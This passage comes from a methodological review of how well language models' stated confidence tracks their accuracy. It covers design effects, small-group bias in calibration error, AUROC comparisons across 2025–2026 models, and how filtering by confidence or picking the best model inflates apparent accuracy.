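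Asking the same question again adds especially little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The effective number of ratings cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated ratings, so even the model with the lowest correlation would not have reached the equivalent of two independent ratings with more repetition.

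Repeating a question is useful for finding out how firmly a model holds its answer. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that its classification of a model's knowledge of a question stabilised after about 100 answers to 20 rewordings. To estimate a knowledge group's accuracy, however, it is better to use those 100 answers on new species.

Questions built from the same material can also be closely related. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) derived 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules. Treating the rule as the unit of analysis made the intervals 3.2 times wider and raised the p-value for the difference between the two best models from 0.15 to 0.51.

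They put the effective sample size at about 130, using a correlation of 0.896 within rules. That sample size is probably too low. With a correlation that high, models would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for almost every rule, but only 7.3% of the combinations of model and rule had an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. Squaring the 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10, so the 5,180 questions are worth roughly 500 independent ones.

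With few clusters, the corrections become unreliable. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and warns that with 11 to 20 models as clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8 to 12% of the time. The bacterial study has 22 models, just above that range.

The design effect applies in full when one model rates its knowledge of a species, because all its answers about that species belong to the same knowledge group. But dividing by a design effect would be a mistake when comparing two models that answer the same questions. *Who Gets Named* points out that the shared difficulty then largely cancels out, which makes the comparison more precise.

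### What a minimum removes

A minimum group size removes unstable figures, but it is more likely to exclude models that rarely use the top rating, Extensive. GPT-4 gave that rating to 111 species and GPT-4o-mini to 1,391. With a minimum of 30 labelled species, GPT-4 stays in the analysis of a bacterial trait only if at least 27% of its Extensive species have a label for that trait, whereas GPT-4o-mini needs only about 2%. A minimum of 250 for each model would exclude GPT-4 from every trait. Yet sparing use of the top rating may be a sign that the rating is informative.

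Here are three invented models.

| Model | Species rated Extensive | Accuracy, Limited | Accuracy, Extensive | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 74% | 95% | 21 points |
| B | 300 | 72% | 82% | 10 points |
| C | 1,200 | 70% | 76% | 6 points |

The average rise is 12.3 points across all three models, 8 points with a minimum of 30 answers per group, and 6 points with a minimum of 500. Each average is correct, but they cover different sets of models. The smaller figures may be closer to the truth, because Model A's 95% is uncertain: it comes from 19 right answers out of 20. If A's accuracy had been lower for Extensive than for Limited, the same minimum would have made the average rise look larger.

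Removing only the small group and keeping the rest of the model's results causes another error. The Limited average would then include all three models (72%), but the Extensive average would include only B and C (79%). Accuracy would appear to rise by 7 points, although B and C improve by 8 points on average. Researchers should remove the whole model from that comparison, as the stricter wording in the bacterial study requires.

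Comparing confidence signals fairly, on the same items, can exclude much of the data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with two other signals, one from the model's internals and one from agreement among repeated answers. The three signals were available for 1,166, 2,400 and 2,451 items, but only 842 items had all three. Those 842 items came from 10 experimental conditions, while the agreement signal alone covered 29, so the comparison leaves out most of the conditions.

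Researchers should set the minimum number of answers per group before they see the accuracies, so that they can't choose the value that gives the clearest trend. They should then repeat the analysis with other minimums, such as 10, 30 and 100, and report how many models remain each time. A list of the excluded groups, with their sizes and the number of right answers in each class, would let readers check whether the excluded models were unusual.

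### Keeping the small groups

A hierarchical model keeps every group and gives small ones less influence. It estimates each group's accuracy partly from the group's own answers and partly from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose that models average 80% on the species they rate Extensive, and that the differences between models are such that this average deserves as much weight as 40 answers. Two models with a measured accuracy of 90% would then get different estimates:

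- 9 of 10 right: (9 + 32)/(10 + 40) = 82%
- 270 of 300 right: (270 + 32)/(300 + 40) = 88.8%

The 32 is 80% of the 40 added answers. In practice, the hierarchical model estimates the weight from the data. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method so that estimates for subject areas with few questions draw on results from related areas, while estimates for areas with many questions depend mainly on their own results.

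*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such analyses, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used this software to compare hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole clusters from the data. Both methods account for answers being related, but the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

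These statistical models require more assumptions than simpler methods. NIST, the US standards agency, found in its report AI 800-3 that they estimate uncertainty more efficiently when they are well specified, and that researchers can check some of the assumptions. For self-rated knowledge, the doubtful assumption is that language models with small Extensive groups resemble the others. If model A is 95% accurate on its 20 species because it uses the top rating selectively, partial pooling will move its estimate towards those of less selective models. A researcher can reduce this problem by including how often each model uses the top rating as a predictor. Even then, the interval for model A will be wide because it has only 20 answers.

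Another option is to set a maximum width for the interval instead of a minimum number of answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a procedure that stops testing a model on a task once the interval for its performance is narrow enough. With knowledge groups, this would mean adding species until the smallest group's interval was no wider than the chosen maximum.

### Small groups exaggerate calibration error

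Small groups also distort expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 30 answers a confidence of 80%. It will usually get a few more or a few fewer than 24 right. ECE treats both gaps as positive, so they don't cancel out across bins. The average gap from chance alone is about 5.8 points with 30 answers in a bin and 2.0 points with 250.

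Comparing ECE between datasets of different sizes can therefore mislead. With ten equally full bins and accuracy around 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 7 points on 200 answers and 1.4 points on 5,000. The same bias affects comparisons between all of a model's answers and a small subset of them.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a simulated image classifier that was perfectly calibrated. Across a million simulated samples of 200 answers each, sorted into the usual 15 bins of equal width, ECE was consistently large even though the true error was zero. Using fewer bins reduces this bias, but with too few, real overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate results than bins of equal width.

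They recommend two corrected versions. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it, which worked better for perfectly calibrated models. The other, the sweep method, worked better for miscalibrated models. It starts with two bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep method for all its calibration measurements. *ConfidenceBench* supplements ordinary ECE with a smoothed version that has no sharp boundaries between bins.

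Like isotonic regression, the sweep method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it can't test whether that is true.

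## Do more confident answers turn out to be more accurate across models and subjects?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. They measured confidence by the probability a model gave to each letter, rather than asking the model to state its confidence. Calibration improved with model size but got worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above".

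Most studies from 2025 and 2026 ask the model to state its confidence. In most models tested this way, answers with higher confidence are right more often. However, the stated confidence is usually too high and separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

### Hard questions and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered six question sets, each with 86 to 2,503 questions after cleaning, and stated probabilities from 0 to 1. On average, the models gave their preferred answer a probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

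That average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. Every model except the smallest was underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did well.

The question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US life tables.

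| Guess must be within | Average stated probability | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence moved in the right direction, but by 46 points while the true probability moved by 82. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and have long known it in people. Michael and colleagues point out that it needs no special explanation, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

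The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better on this task. Their stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. But this is an easy test of self-assessment because the prompt gives the width of the range. A model can rate a one-year range as harder than a 20-year range without any information about gaps in its own knowledge.

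The same pattern appears across medical subjects. Boie and colleagues gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Averaged over the models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases, where accuracy was highest, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was lowest and the models were consistently overconfident. ECE varied less between models, from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o.

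With only 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would get an ECE of between 0.02 and 0.05 by chance, depending on how many bins its ratings fill. The ECE for skin diseases may therefore be no worse than a perfectly calibrated model would get, but the ECE for preventive medicine is much higher than chance would produce. ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and Boie and colleagues report no AUROC, so a doctor can't tell from their results whether the most confident answers within a specialty are the safest.

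Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared confidence with accuracy across both models and subjects. They asked ten models 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and had them state a probability from 1 to 100 with each answer. Answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate, but several models were far too confident. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated.

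Eight models also answered 1,000 image-based questions from MMMU-Pro, a harder set. All eight were overconfident on average. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 59.6 points for the worst model. A model's calibration on one set of questions is therefore a poor predictor of its calibration on a harder set.

### Ranking models by accuracy and by calibration

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, which each model answered three times with a probability from 0 to 100. The questions were of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

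They conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Their main example is weak because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model at 82.7%, has the same Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places (0.103). Boie and colleagues' results support the conclusion better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE but ranked third in accuracy.

The Brier score is also an awkward measure of calibration, because it depends partly on accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare each model with a guesser who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% confidence, which gives a score of 0.1875. Five models scored worse, but they aren't necessarily badly calibrated, because a model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. A calibrated model's expected score can't exceed 0.25, however, so the worst score, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,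 does show serious miscalibration.

Brier scores can be adjusted for accuracy by comparing them with the score from stating the same confidence every time. Someone who is right with frequency p and always states p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). For Gemini 3.1 Pro that would be 0.143, so its varying ratings improved the score by 0.040. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.105, which is 0.103 better than the 0.208 expected from always stating 70.5%. The volunteer's ratings therefore contained considerably more information than Gemini's, although their Brier scores were almost equal.

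Some of the positive relation between confidence and accuracy in this benchmark comes from its design. A quarter of the questions are unknowable, and the models tended to state 25% for these. A model that did so and stated a high number for every other question would show a positive relation even if it couldn't distinguish between questions of the same kind. However, for Claude Opus 4.6, at least, accuracy rose steadily over the whole range of stated probabilities.

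### Twenty models on the same 524 questions

Cacioli (2026), *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, makes the broadest comparison of discrimination. Twenty models answered 524 questions in six tracks covering abilities such as learning, attention and social reasoning. For each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Cacioli combined the two choices into a score from 0 (withdraw and don't bet) to 3 (keep and bet).

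| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 0.646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.7% | 0.617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 0.539 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 0.522 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 92.6% | 0.518 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60.3% | 0.483 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 0.031 |

Higher confidence went with higher accuracy in 16 of the 20 models, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. There was almost no relation in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think, or Gemma 3 1B, which was by far the least accurate model. In DeepSeek-R1, higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

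Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and the ones it withdrew were right just as often as the ones it kept. Qwen 80B Think withdrew only five of 524 answers. When a model keeps nearly every answer, its ratings vary too little for AUROC to measure much. Among the 14 models that passed Cacioli's check for usable ratings, those that kept more answers tended to have lower AUROCs (a rank correlation of −0.80). Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on the benchmark with the kiosk question, where it could choose any number from 0 to 100 and could not answer many of the questions. Its AUROC of 0.522 on the keep-or-withdraw test may reflect the yes-or-no choice and the easy questions more than the model itself.

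The results also varied between tracks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.965 in one track and 0.485 in another. But it made only about 38 errors in total, so each figure depends on only a few wrong answers.

### DeepSeek-R1's reversed ratings

DeepSeek-R1 kept 18.1% of its answers, and only 25.3% of those were right, compared with 98.6% of the answers it withdrew. Anyone who used these ratings to choose answers would have selected mostly errors, as Cacioli warns.

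Swapping the labels turns R1's AUROC of 0.031 into 0.969. Taken at face value, this would mean that R1 has by far the best self-knowledge of the 20 models but expresses it backwards. For example, it could have interpreted "withdraw" as the choice for a finished answer. The exact wording of the question could affect how likely this misreading is.

Cacioli's figures for the separate tracks suggest a less interesting explanation, that R1 got nearly every question in one track wrong and kept those answers, while it got nearly everything else right and withdrew those answers. R1 has an AUROC of 0.504 in the metacognition track, 0.000 in the prospective regulation track, and none in the other four, probably because AUROC can't be calculated when every answer is right. The published percentages imply that R1 kept 71 wrong answers, and the prospective regulation track has 72 questions.

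If so, R1's ratings mainly distinguish one type of question from the others. Swapping the labels would identify the bad track but would not help find errors within a track, so the 0.969 would not be evidence of detailed self-knowledge. R1's accuracy elsewhere is close to 99%, so getting almost a whole track wrong could be due to a problem with the format of its replies. R1 also withdrew hundreds of correct answers, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the question, or a default reply to it, than like doubt.

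R1's results with numerical probabilities point the same way. On the lifespan questions, its ECE was 0.031, among the lowest of the 11 models, and its overconfidence grew less with difficulty than that of any other model. These were different questions, so the results can't settle what happened in Cacioli's test. Asking R1 for a number from 0 to 100 on the same 524 questions, and separately swapping the words "keep" and "withdraw", would give better evidence. The other 19 models took the same test with the same two choices, so their AUROCs might also change if they were asked differently.

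### Confident models and confident answers

Some studies seem to show that confidence and accuracy are inversely related. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models, all now old, on 655 examination questions from five medical specialties and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions. The models divided 100% among the four options of each question. Those with higher average confidence in their correct answers tended to be less accurate overall (r = −0.40). GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of about 76%.

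This correlation compares models with one another, so it could help someone choose between them. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o's more confident answers are more accurate than its less confident ones. The relationship between confidence and accuracy within one model can be very different from the relationship across models.

| | Answers at 60% confidence | Answers at 90% confidence | Average confidence | Overall accuracy |
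|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 56 of 80 right (70%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 66% | 74% |
| Model B | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 84% | 46% |
| Both | 62 of 100 right (62%) | 58 of 100 right (58%) | 75% | 60% |

Within each model, accuracy is 20 points higher at 90% confidence than at 60%. But the more confident model is much less accurate overall. Across all 200 answers, accuracy falls slightly as confidence rises, because most of the answers at 90% come from the less accurate model. A user of model A who saw only the pooled results in the bottom row might ignore useful ratings.

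If more accurate models also give higher confidence ratings, pooled answers will show a positive relation between confidence and accuracy even when no model rates its own right answers higher than its wrong ones. To test whether ratings can sort a model's answers by accuracy, researchers should calculate the relation separately for each model before averaging.

Omar and colleagues compared each model's confidence in its right and wrong answers, and the differences were small. GPT-4o's average confidence was 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. They report this 5.4-point gap as the largest, although their table includes a 5.9-point gap for Llama-3-70B. Four models, including Qwen2-7B, were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

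A small gap between average ratings can still be useful if the ratings vary little. If GPT-4o's ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the published averages and standard deviations imply an AUROC of about 0.60, similar to what Cacioli found for many newer models. The same calculation gives 0.47 for Qwen2-7B. The better of these older models therefore showed a weak tendency to rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones, while the worst showed no such tendency.

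The correlation between models is also less certain than its p-value of 0.001 implies. It is −0.43 with a p-value of 0.17 when calculated from the 12 models' overall figures. The p-value of 0.001 probably comes from counting each combination of model and specialty separately, although one model's results in five specialties are hardly independent.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 19 models label 198 portraits as real or AI-generated and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They contrast the models' largely uninformative ratings with those of 1,667 adults, whose confidence had a correlation of 0.379 with their accuracy. But the two results measure different things. The models' ratings test whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. The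 adults rated their confidence in a survey after the task, so their correlation shows only that more confident people tended to be more accurate.

*Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Hanss, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrary result within single models. Before answering each of 150 psychiatry questions, three OpenAI models rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to answer it well. Confidence had no significant correlation with accuracy in GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and a weak inverse correlation in GPT-3.5.

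GPT-4o got only 19 questions wrong, and with so few errors an AUROC of 0.60 would usually not be significant at the study's 1% level. The null results for the two better models therefore don't rule out the weak link between confidence and accuracy that other studies found. They do rule out a strong link, because the same test easily detected one between accuracy and how consistently the model gave the same answer over ten attempts, with a correlation of 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for GPT-4.

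### Models released in mid-2026

Newer models are more accurate, but their ratings have some of the same faults. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. It gave a probability for each, then worked on all of them for about three weeks. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after Khaitan and colleagues removed those that had already been solved or had faulty statements.

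| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

These confidence ratings are useless as probabilities. They averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. They were much better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, so a mathematician with limited time could sensibly have started with the problems rated 80% or more.

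That figure is based on nine successes, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Five of the nine came from two groups of related problems that were solved by the same arguments, so the true uncertainty is larger. However, the model had discarded every problem it rated below 50%. If those problems were in fact harder, including them would have made the model's ordering of the problems look better.

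GPT-5.6 Sol, a closely related model, gave far less informative ratings on another task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of question-answering agents, it rated almost all of its answers between 90 and 100. Its average confidence was about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated under the simpler conditions, but it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

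Kim and colleagues tested 14 models in June 2026 and five more released in July. Confidence was inflated in the June group but better in the leading July models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Small differences between models mean little, because each model rated the 198 portraits only once in the main test, and changing the four example portraits in the prompt flipped about a quarter of the answers. The results may not apply to the stronger models released since.

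### When confidence fails to sort the answers

Higher confidence goes with higher accuracy most reliably in large models that use much of the rating scale, on questions that clearly differ in difficulty. The simplest failure occurs when the ratings hardly vary. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, a 2026 audit of a small model that runs on the user's own device, found an average stated confidence of 98.8% on factual questions and an AUROC of 0.471. Three other small models had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Users can easily detect this failure without marking any answers, because they can see that nearly all the ratings are the same.

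Confidence can fail to track accuracy when a task contains a misleading clue. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked six models to match three short texts on happiness with their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45, and to rate their confidence. Writing style was a misleading clue, because the 17-year-old had written the most formal text and the 45-year-old the most casual one. Over about 700 sessions of this task, confidence was unrelated or inversely related to correctness in five of the six models. DeepSeek V4, when it saw the texts without any background, was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average of 67%.

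Lee used only three texts and chose them because they contradict the stereotype, so the result can't show how often this happens. But it does show that if one clue determines both the answer and the confidence, a strong but misleading clue produces confident errors, much as a famous wrong answer does.

Confidence also tracks accuracy less closely on harder questions. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on 500 English multiple-choice questions and on translators' versions of them in 16 African languages. The main measure of confidence was the probability a model gave to its answer, not a rating it stated. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was much lower. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was the same, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. Across models and languages,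 AUROC rose by about 0.06 for every ten points of accuracy.

Lucky guesses can explain part of this. Suppose a model can perfectly distinguish the answers it knows from its guesses, and each question has four options.

| Overall accuracy | Known | Guessed right | Guessed wrong | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 7% | 20% | 0.96 |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.75 |

On four-option questions, a model with 40% accuracy gets half of its right answers by guessing, and it can't tell which guesses will be right. This also helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could reach 0.714 while solving only 10% of its problems, since those problems were proofs, which can't be solved by picking one of four options.

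Guessing limits AUROC even more when questions have only two options. Average accuracy for biofilm formation in the bacterial study was about 53%. On true-or-false questions with evenly split answers, a model with that accuracy could not get an AUROC above 0.56, even if its confidence ratings identified every guess.

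## Why can filtering by confidence make a model look better than it is?

The example in which filtering raised accuracy from 62% to 94% comes from a small experiment in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, an August 2026 review of eight years of language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, attempted 100 grade-school mathematics problems four times each, and its most common answer to each counted as final. A statistical model scored these answers using seven signals, such as how well the four attempts agreed and how long they were. It learned from 80 problems at a time and scored the other 20, so the correct answer to a problem never affected that problem's score.

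| Final answers, ranked by confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Next 25 | 6 | 24% |
| Last 25 | 9 | 36% |
| All 100 | 62 | 62% |

The 50 answers ranked highest by confidence contained only three errors. The ranking was much less useful for the other 50, where the higher-ranked 25 had three fewer correct answers than the lowest-ranked 25, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

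### Where the gain comes from

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy of the kept answers and that of the dropped answers, weighted by their shares:

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy of kept answers + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of dropped answers

Subtracting this from the accuracy of the kept answers gives the gain from filtering:

gain = (1 − coverage) × (accuracy of kept answers − accuracy of dropped answers)

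Keeping the top 50 answers gives a gain of 0.5 × (94 − 30) = 32 points. Keeping the top 75 gives 0.25 × (70.7 − 36) = 8.7 points.

Filtering by confidence is legitimate. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* suggests accepting the more confident half of the answers and sending the rest to further attempts, a larger model or a person. It presents the result as a way to sort answers, not as an improvement in overall accuracy. It would be a mistake to read 94% as the system's accuracy.

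The 94% accuracy on the kept answers is also uncertain. It comes from 47 correct answers out of 50, which gives a Wilson interval of 84% to 98%. The researcher also designed the statistical model after seeing which answers were right, so the result needs to be confirmed on new problems.

The size of the gain is also a poor guide to the quality of the ratings, because it depends on coverage and on the model's starting accuracy. If kept answers are 20 points more accurate than dropped ones, the gain is 2 points at 90% coverage and 18 points at 10%. In the test of 20 models on 524 questions, Cacioli calculated the gain from keeping the most confident 70% of each model's answers. GPT-5.4 nano gained 4.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.0, although Sonnet's ratings separated right from wrong answers much better (an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.565). Sonnet was already right on 92.7% of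 the questions, so it could have gained at most 7.3 points, while GPT-5.4 nano could have gained up to 20.4.

Filtering by confidence lowers accuracy when the dropped answers are more accurate than the kept ones. Keeping only the half of DeepSeek-R1's answers with the highest ratings lowered its accuracy by 14.3 points, because its higher ratings went with lower accuracy.

A gain can appear even when the ratings seem to contain no information. Gemma 3 1B had an AUROC of 0.483, slightly worse than chance, yet its accuracy rose by 12.6 points at 50% coverage. Cacioli attributes this to the model's low overall accuracy of 60.3%. But a random half of its answers would also be about 60% right, so a gain of 12.6 points would be extremely unlikely by chance.

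Ties are a more likely cause. The confidence score in this test had only four values, so a cut at exactly 50% probably splits a large group of answers with the same score, and something other than confidence decides which of them stay. If the software leaves tied answers in their original order, the kept half will contain more questions from the start of the test, and those questions may be easier. Qwen 80B Think, whose ratings were almost as uninformative, gained 3.6 points at 50% coverage. Filters based on labels such as Extensive avoid this problem if they keep or drop all answers with the same label together.

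### The kept questions are easier

Suppose two models answer one question about each of 200 famous and 800 obscure species.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on famous species | 95% | 97% |
| Accuracy on obscure species | 65% | 75% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 species | 71.0% | 79.4% |
| Species rated Extensive | 100 famous | 200 famous, 200 obscure |
| Accuracy on species rated Extensive | 95% | 86% |

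Model B is better on both kinds of species, but the filter makes model A look nine points better. The two filtered scores cover different sets of species. A's set includes only famous species, while half of B's are obscure. On the 100 species that A rated Extensive, B would score about 97%.

In this example, the ratings are unrelated to accuracy within each kind of species. Both models score higher after filtering only because the filter raises the share of famous species, from 20% to 100% for A and from 20% to 50% for B.

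The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a new version of a model answers every question as well as the old one but gives the top rating more often, its filtered accuracy will probably fall, and users may conclude that the model has become worse.

The models in the bacterial study differed widely in how often they rated their own knowledge as Extensive, yet Münch and colleagues chose the best model for each trait by comparing accuracies within the Extensive groups. That comparison favours models that give that rating only to a few famous species.

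A model deserves credit for being selective, but selectivity also leaves fewer answers to use, and filtered accuracy doesn't measure that loss. Model A's filter yields 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while model B's yields 344 right and 56 wrong. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how useful the additional right answers are.

### A class that disappears

In the bacterial study, balanced accuracy rose most for Gram staining, from 69.5% to 98.1% after filtering. A filter could produce this jump just by removing one class of species.

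The trait prompt on MicrobeLLM allows three answers for Gram staining: negative, positive and variable. The example below uses invented numbers of species. Recall is the share of a class that the model classifies correctly.

| True class | Species | Right | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2,000 | 1,962 | 98.1% |
| Positive | 1,000 | 981 | 98.1% |
| Variable | 65 | 8 | 12.3% |

Balanced accuracy is (98.1 + 98.1 + 12.3)/3 = 69.5%. Suppose the filter removes only the 65 variable species. Two classes remain, and balanced accuracy rises to (98.1 + 98.1)/2 = 98.1%. These are the published balanced accuracies before and after filtering, although no answer has changed and the filter has removed only 2% of the species. Plain accuracy would rise only from 96.3% to 98.1%.

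The example shows only that losing a class could explain the jump. This explanation is plausible partly because Münch and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on this trait largely to Gram-variable species. Also, when all three classes are present, a model can only reach a balanced accuracy of 98.1% if it classifies at least 94.3% of the Gram-variable species correctly, even if it makes no errors on the other two classes. So either the Extensive group contained no Gram-variable species, or the model classified nearly all of them correctly. If the group contained between 1 and 17, the model must have classified every one correctly.

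That is possible. Some species, such as *Gardnerella vaginalis*, are well known for staining inconsistently, and models may do better on these than on obscure species. The two percentages may also come from different models, and a better model could have recognised the Gram-variable species that others missed.

The main text does not give the number of Gram-variable species in each knowledge group, but readers can count the ones the chosen model rated Extensive in the published database. If there are none, the average no longer includes the third class, and most of the 28.7-point gain probably comes from that change. If there are 20 and the model classified 19 or more correctly, the filter did select species on which the model is more accurate.

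The result also depends on how the software treats an empty class. In the invented example, leaving the class out gives 98.1%. Counting its recall as zero gives 65.4%, which would make the same filter seem to worsen the model.

The trend test uses the same kind of balanced accuracy, so it is also affected if Gram-variable species are common in the Limited group and absent from the Extensive group. A 28-point rise in Gram staining accuracy between Limited and Extensive would by itself account for about three points of the seven-point total rise in an average over nine equally weighted traits.

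Removing a whole class can also lower the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all eight species at biosafety level 3 correctly and had a balanced accuracy of 91% for biosafety. Its average recall for levels 1 and 2 must therefore have been about 86.5%, which would become its score if a filter removed those eight species. The filter would probably keep most of them, though, because they are well known.

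Filtering can also inflate plain accuracy. The model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate because only 10 of 100 species form spores. If a filter keeps 60 species and only one of them forms spores, the model's accuracy rises to 98%, although it still can't identify any spore-formers.

Filtering by confidence can also change the score that a model could get by guessing, because it can change the mix of correct answers. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to read short research pitches and predict the prestige of the journals that had published the underlying articles. Each test contained equal numbers of pitches from four tiers of journals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models were much more accurate on the pitches about which they were most confident, but those pitches may not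 have been evenly split among the tiers. If 30 of 40 confident predictions concerned pitches from the top tier, a model that always predicted the top tier would be right on 75% of them. A filtered accuracy of 80% would then be only 5 percentage points better than always giving the same answer, although it would look 55 points better than guessing.

### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose that 31 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on the species they rate Extensive, and that a researcher measures each one's accuracy on 30 of these species. Some models will get more than 24 right by luck, and others fewer. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will be about 28 out of 30 on average, or 93.5%. That is 13.5 points too high, although every individual measurement was fair. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives 15 points, but it allows for scores above 100%.)

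When a researcher picks the highest of many uncertain scores, that score is usually partly due to luck, and the model that earned it will tend to do worse on new species. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 250 answers per model, the best score would still be about 5 points too high.

Models often make the same mistakes, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between any two models' scores were 0.5, the best score on 30 species would be roughly 10 points too high.

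Balanced accuracy inflates the best model's score further when a class is rare. Suppose only two of the 30 species form spores and each model's true recall is 80% for both classes. About 20 of the 31 models will get both spore-formers right, and the best of those 20 will also have scored above 80% on the other 28 species by chance. Its balanced accuracy will be about 96% on average, 16 points above its true value of 80%.

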